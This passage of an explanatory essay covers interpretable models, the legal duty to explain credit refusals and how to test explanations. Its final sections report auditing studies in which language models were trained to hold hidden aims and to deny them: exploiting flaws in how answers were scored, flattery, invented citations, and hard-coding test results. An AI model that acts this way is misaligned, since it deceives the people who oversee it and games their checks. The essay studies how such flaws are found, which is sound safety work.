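A loan officer can read each contribution from a graph. Suppose *b* is 70, the income curve is at −9 for an income of 31,000, and the debt curve is at −7 for a debt share of 42 per cent. The applicant then scores 70 − 9 − 7 = 54. Her income lowers her score by nine points whatever her debts are, whereas in the bank's network the drop from revealing her income depended on whether her debt share was already known. Curves are also more flexible than the straight lines of a linear model. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) gives the example of re-arrest, where the risk should fall with age and then level off.

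Nobody could interpret a separate curve for each pixel of a photograph, so designers of image models put a readable step inside the network. In a concept bottleneck, one part of the network estimates named concepts, such as "red wings" and "hooked beak", and a second part predicts the bird's species from those estimates alone. Training penalises mistakes about the concepts as well as the species, so someone has to label the concepts in the training photographs. A user who sees a wrong concept can correct it and get a new prediction.

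A prototype network compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs. In Rudin's 2018 paper, one identifies a clay-coloured sparrow because the bird's head, throat and feathers resemble stored examples. The network predicts the species by adding up the weighted similarities, so the comparisons are part of the calculation.

### Does accuracy suffer?

Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for tables of meaningful features, and lending is one of her best examples. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues submitted an additive model instead, found no loss of accuracy and won a prize. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores for FICO, had reported in 2001 that his scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights.

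A recent medical comparison supports this. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested an explainable boosting machine, a popular kind of additive model, on survey data about heart disease. The additive model scored 0.8430, the same as XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. TabICL, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables, scored 0.8440. The additive model took 0.1 seconds to make predictions for 88,413 people, while TabICL took 19 minutes.

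Rudin's 2025 paper attributes such ties to noise, meaning that people with identical records can have different outcomes. If 30 out of 100 applicants with the same form fail to repay, no model that uses only the form can be right about more than 70 of them, and a simple rule may already match that accuracy.

On some tables, the gap between readable and opaque models is large. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets using macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives every category equal weight. On one dataset, logistic regression (a linear model for categories) scored 0.701 and XGBoost 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored only 0.476, a decision tree 0.844 and XGBoost 0.942. Rudin would fairly object that linear models and ordinary trees are weak examples of readable models, but a better one would still have a large gap to close. Even for re-arrest, results vary. *Accuracy, Fairness,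 and Interpretability of Machine Learning Criminal Recidivism Models* (Ingram, Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) used parole data from Georgia and found trade-offs between accuracy, fairness and readability.

Rudin also wrote in 2025 that neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems because they can't. That claim now looks doubtful. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a public benchmark that ranks methods on tabular datasets by Elo, a chess rating system. A default random forest has a rating of 1,000, and a 400-point lead means an expected ten wins for every loss (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). *TabAbax* (2026) lists 99 methods and gives TabPFN-3.5, a pretrained neural network, a rating of 1,859. The network's developers report 1,866 in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026).

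But Elo counts wins and ignores their size. A network that beat the additive model on every dataset by 0.001, TabICL's lead on the heart data, would get a very high rating. The bank therefore needs to know the size of the gap on its own applications. Rudin's milder policy proposal would produce that figure by requiring any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task.

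The bank would have to try several readable methods. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 of them on 216 datasets. For predicting a number, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, tended to do best. For choosing between two categories, such as repaid or not, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics didn't reliably predict which would be. The study included no black boxes, so it can't show how much accuracy, if any, the bank would lose by choosing a readable method.

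Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate for images and text. She argues that these problems have little noise, because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. Her explanation for the ties on tabular data therefore gives no reason to expect ties on images and text. She reports that prototype networks were about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from, but her own group developed these models.

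### Many good models

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. For a class of models *F*, the Rashomon set contains every model whose error is close to the lowest possible:

{ *f* in *F* : error(*f*) ≤ lowest error in *F* + ε }

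The analyst chooses ε, which might be one percentage point.

Rudin uses this to explain why accurate readable models should exist. If a complicated curve fits the data well, and so does every curve within a wide enough range around it, some of those curves will be smoother and simpler. Noise widens the range because it blurs the differences between models. The argument makes a readable model likely but doesn't guarantee one, and in 2018 Rudin presented it as a theory that might not hold. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that large Rashomon sets tend to occur alongside simple, accurate models.

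But the same abundance makes any single model's reasons less certain. In about seven of Angelino and colleagues' ten tests, CORELS produced a list that predicted no arrest for a 24-year-old with two previous offences. In the rest, the list had an extra rule that predicted arrest for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three offences. The lists differed even though any two of the training sets shared eight-ninths of their records.

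Each list fully explains its own prediction, but whether the 24-year-old counts as a risk depends on which records the software happened to receive. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, describes the general problem that models can fit the data equally well while processing it in substantially different ways. The applicant the bank refused might likewise find that another, equally accurate list would have accepted her.

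Breiman suggested combining the good models into one. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* points out that there may then be many equally good combinations. Another option is to report how much the models disagree. Researchers can now list every good sparse tree for some datasets, so the bank could count how many of them refuse the applicant. If 95 per cent do, the refusal hardly depends on the choice of tree, but if only 55 per cent do, she has good reason to ask for a person to review her case.

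### Readable parts that mislead

A concept bottleneck can pass hidden information through its named concepts, which researchers call leakage. For example, a bird model might give "red wings" a score of 0.91 for one species and 0.93 for another. A person would take both scores to mean that the wings are red, but the part of the network that predicts the species can use the difference to tell the two apart. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that people then can't treat the score as the probability that the concept is present. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to round every concept score to yes or no. Rounding removes the decimals, but it may reduce accuracy if the named concepts leave out information needed for the task.

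*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) objects that critics of leakage rarely say which definition of interpretability it violates, so their complaint is often unfalsifiable. The paper presents a model with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed activations, which the usual measures didn't show to be less interpretable. Asking for a definition is reasonable, but one good test is available. If a user corrects "red wings" to "no", the prediction should change as it would for a bird without red wings. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini and Chakraborti (2025) developed two measures of leakage and found that these measures strongly predict how models behave after such corrections. Leakage therefore matters at least to anyone who wants to correct the model.

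Having too many concepts can also be a problem. Designers can now use models trained on both images and text to score concepts without labelling photographs by hand. *Clarity* (2026) warns that this has led to massive sets of concepts, which are harder to follow.

Prototypes raise a different doubt, because the network learns its own measure of similarity and two patches may be close in its activations for reasons that a person can't see. The stored picture might match because of its shape, its colour or the blur of the background. The caption to Rudin's sparrow example rightly says only that the first prototype "seems to be comparing" the heads. To check, someone would have to change the colour or the background and measure the similarity again, which is the kind of test that post hoc explanations also need.

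Rule lists stop being readable when they get long. The thirtieth rule applies only to people who don't match any of the first 29, so a reader has to keep all 29 in mind to know who it covers. Longer lists were also less stable in Angelino and colleagues' tests. Additive models have the same limit, and *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) calls them highly interpretable only "if they are adequately simple". The experiments with New York flats showed that even short models don't guarantee good decisions.

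People may also mistake the factors in a readable rule for causes. The re-arrest list uses past offences, but wiping someone's record wouldn't make them less likely to offend. Angelino and colleagues say their lists are only for prediction and shouldn't guide policy. In this respect readable models are no better than attributions, though their mistakes may be easier to spot. An additive model of the pneumonia data would probably show asthma lowering the risk, and a doctor who saw that curve could object before the hospital used the model.

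### Readable language models

Language models had seemed to be out of reach for this approach, but researchers have recently tried two ways of making them more readable.

The first is to remove most of the connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI on Python code. After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, eventually leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The one for quotation marks had 12 components and nine connections.

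Gao and colleagues found that the model could still do the task when they replaced every activation outside a circuit with its average, but performance fell sharply when they removed only the circuit. They also used one circuit to predict an unfamiliar mistake. The model judged how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets, which is what happened. A wrong account of the circuit would have been less likely to yield this prediction, but ordinary models made the same mistake, so the mistake alone doesn't show that a model uses this circuit.

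Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues don't expect to build a leading model this way. They chose three circuits because they looked simple, then studied each closely by hand for about a day. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that many of the remaining individual weights can be explained, unlike those of ordinary models. *TopK Language Models* (2025) describes a method that needs less computing power, which limits how many units are active at once instead of how many weights exist. It reports good performance from models only moderately larger than ordinary ones, but their weights remain dense.

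The second approach is a concept bottleneck for text. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. They compiled more than 33,000 concepts, labelled over a trillion tokens of text with them, and trained the model to use them just before it chooses its words. The score of each possible word is then an exact sum:

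score = contributions of the named concepts + contribution of an unnamed remainder

An engineer can see which concepts raised a word's score, and turn one up or down.

Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. They also found that the overhead of adding concepts stayed fixed as models grew, and their measures of interpretability improved. If others confirm this, it will be a much better trade-off than sparse weights. So far, though, the evidence comes from the company that makes the model, and the comparison is with other small models, not the most capable ones.

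The sum is also exact only for the last step. The concept module holds 4 per cent of the parameters, and most of the rest belong to an ordinary network that computes how active each concept is. If the bank used such a model and found that "financial risk" had raised the score of the word "refuse", it would know the concept mattered. It would still have to find out whether the applicant's debts or her postcode had activated "financial risk".

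## What do laws require explanations to show?

The law may require a bank to explain why it refused a loan, even if the bank cannot interpret its lending model. The European Union and the United States both have such rules for credit, and American law has a related rule for medical software. The rules differ in who receives the explanation and in how explicitly they require it to be true.

### A ten-euro phone contract

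Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, people can ask the responsible organisation for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a computer makes without human involvement and that significantly affect them. Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

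A mobile phone operator refused a customer, called CK by the Court, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and claimed trade secrecy for the rest. It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. The information therefore seemed to describe a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal.

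A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who listed what CK needed to know: the data about her, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. The judges then asked the Court of Justice whether information is "meaningful" only if the person can verify it, because they feared that any company could otherwise send out false information.

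The Court of Justice answered that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. This makes faithfulness a legal requirement, since a sensible account of a different calculation would not comply. The agency also had to explain why its actual profiling differed from the score it had sent her. Neither a complex formula alone nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017.

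But the ruling, which answers the question about verification together with two others, doesn't require that CK be able to check the explanation herself. A company that claims trade secrecy, or wants to protect data about other people, must give the information to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see. Austrian law had generally refused access whenever disclosure would reveal a trade secret, and the Court ruled that out. CK is better off than before, but if she suspects the explanation is false, she has to persuade an official to examine it.

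France goes further than the GDPR for decisions by public bodies. Under a 2016 law, citizens can ask for the parameters an algorithm applied to their case and, where appropriate, the weight of each. The law also applies to algorithms that only assist an official, which the GDPR right often doesn't cover.

### The AI Act and its dates

The EU's AI Act gives duties to both the provider that develops a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the organisation to interpret its output. Article 86 lets a person harmed by a decision demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation that used the system to make it. The Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so if a vendor built the loan network, the applicant would ask the bank for an explanation, and the bank would depend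 partly on what the vendor had told it.

Article 86 also applies when a loan officer makes the final decision, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation. The explanation has to cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither article includes a measure of accuracy or a phrase as definite as "actually applied". A court would probably not accept a false explanation as meaningful, but it would have to work out for itself how to recognise one.

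Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. Article 13 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, doesn't postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter.

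Read literally, then, Article 86 has given people a right to an explanation since August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so a bank could argue that its system isn't high-risk yet. The Omnibus also exempts high-risk systems already in use when those rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. A bank that installed its network in November 2027 and left the design alone might therefore never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. The wording allows this reading, but it would defeat much of the article's purpose, and judges may well reject it.

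### American reasons for refusal

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has long required American lenders to give refused applicants the specific principal reasons. A lender can't just tell an applicant that her score was too low. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against her, and it usually lists no more than four reasons.

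In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, told lenders that an algorithm's complexity did not excuse vague or inaccurate reasons. It also warned that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may not be possible for less interpretable models. This warning came unusually close to officially requiring a faithfulness test. In 2023 the bureau warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on its sample form when the real reason was something else.

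The bureau withdrew both documents in May 2025, along with 65 others. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* mentions the first, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the second. According to the National Consumer Law Center's summary, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (NCLC, 2025), the bureau didn't question the content of any of the documents. The bureau was still reviewing its guidance, and the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) says the withdrawal is not necessarily final. NCLC (2025) explains how consumer lawyers can still use the documents in court.

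The withdrawal left the Act and Regulation B in force, so lenders must still give applicants accurate reasons. The bureau amended the regulation in 2026, effective 21 July. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes three main changes, none of them to notices of refusal. One may still limit what an applicant can do with a notice, because the bureau now holds that the Act doesn't cover practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group. An applicant who learned that her postcode had counted against her would find it harder to use this Act to challenge the postcode's unequal effects.

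### Three notices for one refusal

The bank's neural network gave the applicant 54 points when she needed 60. Suppose staff change only the income on her form, to 35,000, and the network then gives her 61. The bank could then write these notices.

| Rule | Notice |
|---|---|
| GDPR, if no person took part in the decision | "A computer refused your application. It used every entry on your form, including your income of 31,000 and your debt share of 42 per cent. It gave you 54 points, and the pass mark is 60. With an income of 35,000 and all other entries the same, you would have scored 61 and we would have accepted you." |
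| AI Act, Article 86, if a loan officer decided | "Our software gave you 54 points out of 100. A loan officer considered this score and your application, and refused the loan mainly because your score was under 60 and your debts were high for your income." |
| Regulation B | "Principal reasons for refusal: income insufficient for the amount of credit requested; excessive obligations in relation to income." (A statement of her right not to suffer discrimination goes with it.) |

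The bank can check the American notice with figures it already has. Replacing her income with the average raises her score to 66, and replacing her debt share instead raises it to 64. Either change would have got her accepted, so the bank has good grounds for naming both.

Even when a bank's model is readable, its reasons for refusing credit can depend on the method it uses to choose them. Suppose an applicant loses nine points for her income and seven for her debts under an additive model. The commentary to Regulation B lets the bank choose the reasons by comparing her points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. If those who only just passed tend to have low incomes but ordinary debts, the second comparison may make her debts the main reason, even though she lost more points for her income.

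| | Income | Debt share | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her points | −9 | −7 | 54 |
| Average for all applicants | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Average for those who only just passed | −10 | 0 | 60 |
| **Her shortfall against all applicants** | **9** | **7** | **16** |
| **Her shortfall against those who only just passed** | **−1** | **7** | **6** |

The applicant's main problem is her income when she is compared with all applicants. But her income is slightly better than that of applicants who only just passed, and compared with them, her only problem is her debts. A bank that gave a single reason could give either one, since the model scored both factors.

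A neural network gives the bank more choices, because different attribution methods can assign different importance to the same inputs, as they did with the two matching income fields.

### When the bank chooses the explanation

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that post hoc explanations are unsuitable for meeting legal duties because whoever provides the explanation can choose how to produce it. A developer who explains her own model to find bugs gains nothing by misleading herself. But a bank and an applicant it has refused have opposing interests, since the applicant wants grounds to contest the decision and the bank would rather she had none. The bank also chooses the explanation method, its settings and the comparison data. Different choices give different explanations of the same decision, and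 there is no agreed correct answer to prove a choice wrong, so the bank can pick the explanation that suits it without the applicant being able to tell.

Slack and colleagues' attack, described earlier, required a model built to deceive. The problem Bordt and colleagues describe is more worrying in one respect, because the bank needs only an ordinary model and a few respectable explanation methods.

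A regulator could specify the method and its settings in advance. This would stop the bank from picking the most convenient of several explanations, but the bank would still choose the model. If 20 networks were equally accurate, it could run the official method on each and use the network with the most acceptable reasons. The regulator would also have to decide which question the method should answer, and the two comparisons in the American commentary show that this choice is more than a technical detail.

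Outside audit is a stronger remedy if auditors can run the model. They could tell from refusal letters alone whether the bank was consistent, but not whether it was truthful. The Omnibus lets the EU's AI Office appoint independent auditors, order companies to explain their systems and give access to them, and fine companies that supply misleading information. These powers mostly cover very large online platforms and systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. National authorities would be responsible for the bank's network.

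Audits don't fix the problems with the bank's explanation, though. Bordt and colleagues argue that people with access to a model can often pursue the law's aims directly. An auditor who suspects discrimination can rerun real applications with only the gender changed. She might use an attribution to decide what to test first, but she wouldn't need to assume it was correct.

The applicant could also check some explanations herself if the bank let her rerun her form. One run would show whether an income of 35,000 was enough. The argument about ambiguity is weaker here, because a counterfactual about one form and one model is either true or false. But the bank can still choose which true counterfactuals to give her, so if a different postcode would also have got her accepted, it could mention only the income. She would need many runs to find the postcode, and the bank might refuse them because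 they would also help people game or copy the model. None of the three credit rules entitles her to rerun her form at all.

Bordt and colleagues therefore seem right that a bank can't use its own attribution to show that it behaved properly. Their argument is weaker against narrow claims whose tests someone independent can rerun. The Court of Justice suggested a counterfactual, which is closer to this kind of claim.

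### Advice that a clinician can check

American medical law relies more on the clinician's judgement than on an account of the model. Since 2016, some software that advises clinicians has been exempt from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on this condition, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in 2022 and revised it in January 2026. It advises developers to describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data they used and how well it performed in testing. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify for the exemption, even if it shows a heat map on an X-ray.

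The developer gives this information to the clinician, and the patient gets no right to an explanation. The condition also concerns whether the clinician can judge the advice, not whether the explanation is faithful. Suppose a program recommends a drug and cites a treatment guideline. The clinician can compare the guideline with the patient's record and find the advice sound, even if the program actually based it on which hospital had sent the record. That may be good enough for this patient, but it would not be for a second hospital deciding whether to buy the program.

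### Standards without a pass mark

Legislators often leave technical details to standards bodies, but the main standards on explanations don't yet include a test of faithfulness. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) say that an explanation should correctly reflect how the system reached its output. They call this principle explanation accuracy and distinguish it from the accuracy of the output itself, but they set no threshold and describe measures of explanation accuracy as still under development. The international bodies ISO and IEC published a technical specification on explainability, TS 6254, in 2025. It matches methods to the aims of different groups, such as developers and users, but also sets no threshold.

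European standards could matter more, because a provider that follows an official one is presumed to comply with the part of the AI Act it covers. A clause on testing explanations could make Article 13's general aim measurable. But the standards are late, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists the delays as one reason the high-risk rules were postponed.

In *Managing Explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) warn that common explanation methods can be inaccurate and unstable. They suggest that financial supervisors might accept a less explainable model if it performs better and the bank has adequate safeguards. They are mainly concerned with whether a bank understands and controls its own risks. Even if a supervisor is satisfied on that point and lets the bank keep its model, the bank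 still owes an applicant it turns down accurate reasons for the refusal.

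## What evidence should an explanation carry before a high-stakes decision rests on it?

Standards bodies have set no minimum standard of evidence for explanations, but several groups of researchers have proposed what people who offer them should have to show. An imaginary sales brochure makes these proposals easier to compare. In it, a vendor offers the bank a tool for looking inside its loan network and claims: "Unit 212 detects irregular income and makes the network refuse the applicant. Loan officers who can see it make better decisions." As evidence, the vendor reports that the unit's activity distinguishes irregular incomes from regular ones 80 per cent of the time, shows eight examples, and mentions a survey in which officers called the display helpful.

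### What the proposed standards would catch

Joshi and colleagues, who audited the wording of 186 claims, offer authors a seven-line checklist. An author writes down what she measured, which rung of the causal ladder her method reaches and which rung her claim needs. If the claim needs a higher rung than the method reaches, she has to run a stronger experiment or choose a weaker verb. The vendor recorded only when the unit was active, so it can say only that the unit's activity "correlates with" irregular income. To say that the unit makes the network refuse people, the vendor would have to switch the unit off and see whether the refusals stop. The author also lists the explanations she hasn't ruled out, the conditions she varied, and the models and inputs the claim covers.

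A vendor who found the unit by luck could still fill in that checklist honestly, because a search through thousands of units will probably find one that matches irregular incomes fairly well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to declare what behaviour they are explaining, which kinds of explanation they considered and how they score errors. They should then report how much error the best explanation leaves, how far the result varies with the data and the random seed, whether other explanations fit equally well, and how the same search does on random alternatives. If the best unit in an untrained copy of the loan network reached 78 per cent, the vendor's 80 would be weak evidence. If three other units in the trained network also reached 80, the vendor would have to name all four.

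A claim that holds only for the bank's past applicants can still pass both sets of checks, as long as the vendor discloses that limit. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* requires claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and links each property to a use. To repair a fault, an engineer needs a diagnosis that an experiment could refute. To detect bad reasoning behind outputs that look fine, she needs a method that finds the same mechanism on repeated runs and on unfamiliar inputs. To foresee failures, she needs predictions about untested inputs.

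In one of the paper's examples, researchers used text in chat format to find a sparse autoencoder (SAE) unit for refusing requests, but the unit did not carry over to ordinary web text. Unit 212 might likewise fail on a kind of irregular income that is missing from the bank's records, such as earnings from online videos. The paper also reports that a model for knee X-rays performed significantly better after medical experts corrected the output of its concept bottleneck.

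None of this would show whether loan officers make better decisions, and *The Dead Salmons* explicitly leaves such questions out. Doshi-Velez and Kim make them central to evaluation, which they divide into three levels. At the least demanding level, which they call functionally grounded, researchers measure a stand-in for quality, such as the number of rules in a list, without involving people. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is suitable once experiments have shown that people can use that type of model. They also accept it when a method is too new for trials or a trial would be unethical.

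At the human-grounded level, ordinary people do a simplified task. They might see an explanation and a loan application, then work out the model's output or say what would have to change to reverse the decision. At the application-grounded level, loan officers decide on loans and researchers count the mistakes. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest comparing the tool's explanations with ones people write, which is a harder test than comparing them with no explanation.

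The vendor's survey reaches the middle level at best, because the officers gave opinions but made no decisions. Even a successful trial with officers wouldn't show that the claim about unit 212 is true. A display can improve decisions without describing the network, as the highlighted passages did in the document-matching experiment.

Moshkovitz and colleagues offer the broadest criteria. Their five-point checklist for papers requires a precise objective, claims that an experiment could refute, a faithfulness test that fits the objective, a concrete use, and an evaluation with the intended users in the real setting. The brochure would fail because it has no faithfulness test and no evaluation of the officers' decisions. But the checklist sets no minimum for any test, so a vendor who checked faithfulness on 20 applications and tried the display on six officers could satisfy every point.

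The bank would therefore do best to combine the proposals. It could take its wording from Joshi and colleagues, its statistics from *The Dead Salmons* and its trial with real officers from Doshi-Velez and Kim.

### Networks built around a known answer

For an ordinary network, nobody knows the correct explanation, so nobody can check whether a method has found it. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing methods on networks built to work in a known way.

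*InterpBench* (2024) is a collection of 86 such networks. For 85 of them, the researchers started from networks that a program called Tracr had compiled from code, so they knew which component did what. They then trained new networks to carry out the same steps in matching components. The last network does a simplified version of the name-completion task described earlier, using a circuit that other researchers had proposed for it. It has only six layers of four attention heads each.

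*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) includes a network of this kind in a larger benchmark. Because the researchers know its true connections, they can check whether a method ranks those above the others. A method that ranks all the true connections above the rest scores 1, and random ranking would score about 0.5.

The benchmark also includes four ordinary language models, whose true circuits are unknown. For these, Mueller and colleagues measure how much of the model's behaviour a proposed circuit preserves:

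faithfulness = [*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)] / [*m*(whole model) − *m*(nothing)]

Here *m* is the gap between the model's scores for two answers, such as "Mary" and "John". To find *m* for a circuit, they replace every activation outside it with the corresponding one from a prompt that has a different answer. For "nothing", they replace every activation. Suppose the gap is 5 for the whole model, 3 for the circuit and −3 when they replace everything. The faithfulness is then (3 − (−3)) / (5 − (−3)) = 6/8, or 0.75.

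A circuit can score well on faithfulness if it includes almost the whole model. Mueller and colleagues therefore test each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's connections to all of them, and plot faithfulness against size. Their first score is the area under this curve, which rewards circuits that do the task well. Their second is the area between the curve and 1, which penalises any departure from the model's behaviour. A circuit can outperform the model if it leaves out components that normally work against the right answer. A faithfulness of 1.2, for example, improves the first score but counts as an error of 0.2 in the second, because the circuit no longer explains what the whole model does.

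The best methods for finding circuits either estimated each component's effect on the output or learned which components to keep. In a second part of the benchmark, methods had to locate a concept in the activations and change it so that the model's answers changed as expected. The best method learned from examples of how the answers should change, while SAE units did no better than plain neurons. Mueller and colleagues take the clear differences between methods as a sign of real progress in the field. The rankings help someone choose a method, but a high score on an ordinary model doesn't identify a unique circuit, since several circuits can preserve the same behaviour.

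*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that researchers who competed on the benchmark later in 2025 improved circuit-finding by combining several methods and dropping components whose effects were unstable. Non-linear methods brought substantial gains in locating concepts. Those gains need checking on random networks, because Sutter and colleagues used flexible non-linear maps to fit an algorithm perfectly to models that had learned nothing. The benchmark has some protection against this because part of its test data is private, and for the name-completion task that part uses names that don't appear in the public data. Sutter and colleagues' map failed this kind of test.

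### Searching for a planted flaw

An auditing exercise is closer to the work of a regulator, or of a company deciding whether to release a model. One group trains a model to have a hidden defect, and other people search for it without knowing what it is. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an exercise with a language model whose hidden aim was to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. Three of four teams discovered this aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The result is encouraging, but with only four teams, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 99 per cent. The same teams can't repeat the exercise because they now know the answer.

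Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could run the search thousands of times. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. These combinations gave four versions of each behaviour, or 56 models in total.

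The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated one model at a time and finished with ten guesses about its planted behaviour. A run succeeded if another language model judged any of the guesses correct. The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0 per cent with the best extra tool, which did not examine the model's internals. With that tool, a second language model wrote many different openings, and the audited model continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

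Tools that read or altered the model's activations helped less, and their effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by more than three percentage points.

SAEs gave little benefit overall, although one seemed to help with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with an SAE, but three other tools raised this to 14 or 15. The model was also one of the 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to develop their tools, so the result may overstate how much the SAE helps.

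A tool can also find good evidence without helping the investigator. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE pointed to programming contest formats, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another tool let the agent read 50 ready-made test conversations, and the success rate fell to 30.9 per cent. Agents with this tool questioned the model only about a third as often as agents with chat alone, much like loan officers who stop checking once they have an explanation. Steering the model towards honesty lowered the success rate further, to 22.3 per cent, because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent followed the false leads.

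Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. They deliberately trained each behaviour into a model, and earlier research had found that such narrow training changes only a small, readable part of a model's representations. A flaw that arises during ordinary training may be more spread out.

The tools' success depended heavily on how the behaviours were planted. The average success rate across all the tools was 51.3 per cent on the easiest version of the models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, although the 14 behaviours were the same. On the hardest version, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which version best resembles a natural flaw, so a tool's success rate on planted flaws can't be taken as its rate on real ones.

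The scoring is also generous, since the agent can make nine wrong guesses out of ten without penalty. An auditor who reported nine nonexistent faults to a bank would waste months of people's time. A bank that copies this exercise should include some sound models and count the false reports. However, Sheshadri and colleagues point out that a more capable agent might make better use of the tools.

### Fourteen flaws against twelve

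Suppose the bank plants a flaw in each of 40 copies of its loan network. Auditors with explanations search 20 of them and find 14 flaws. Auditors without explanations search the other 20 and find 12. The success rates are 70 and 60 per cent, so explanations seem to add 10 points. The standard error of that difference is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 20 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 20) = 0.15

The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 × 0.15, or about 29 points, on either side, so it runs from a loss of 19 points to a gain of 39. The bank therefore can't claim either that the explanations helped its auditors or that they were useless.

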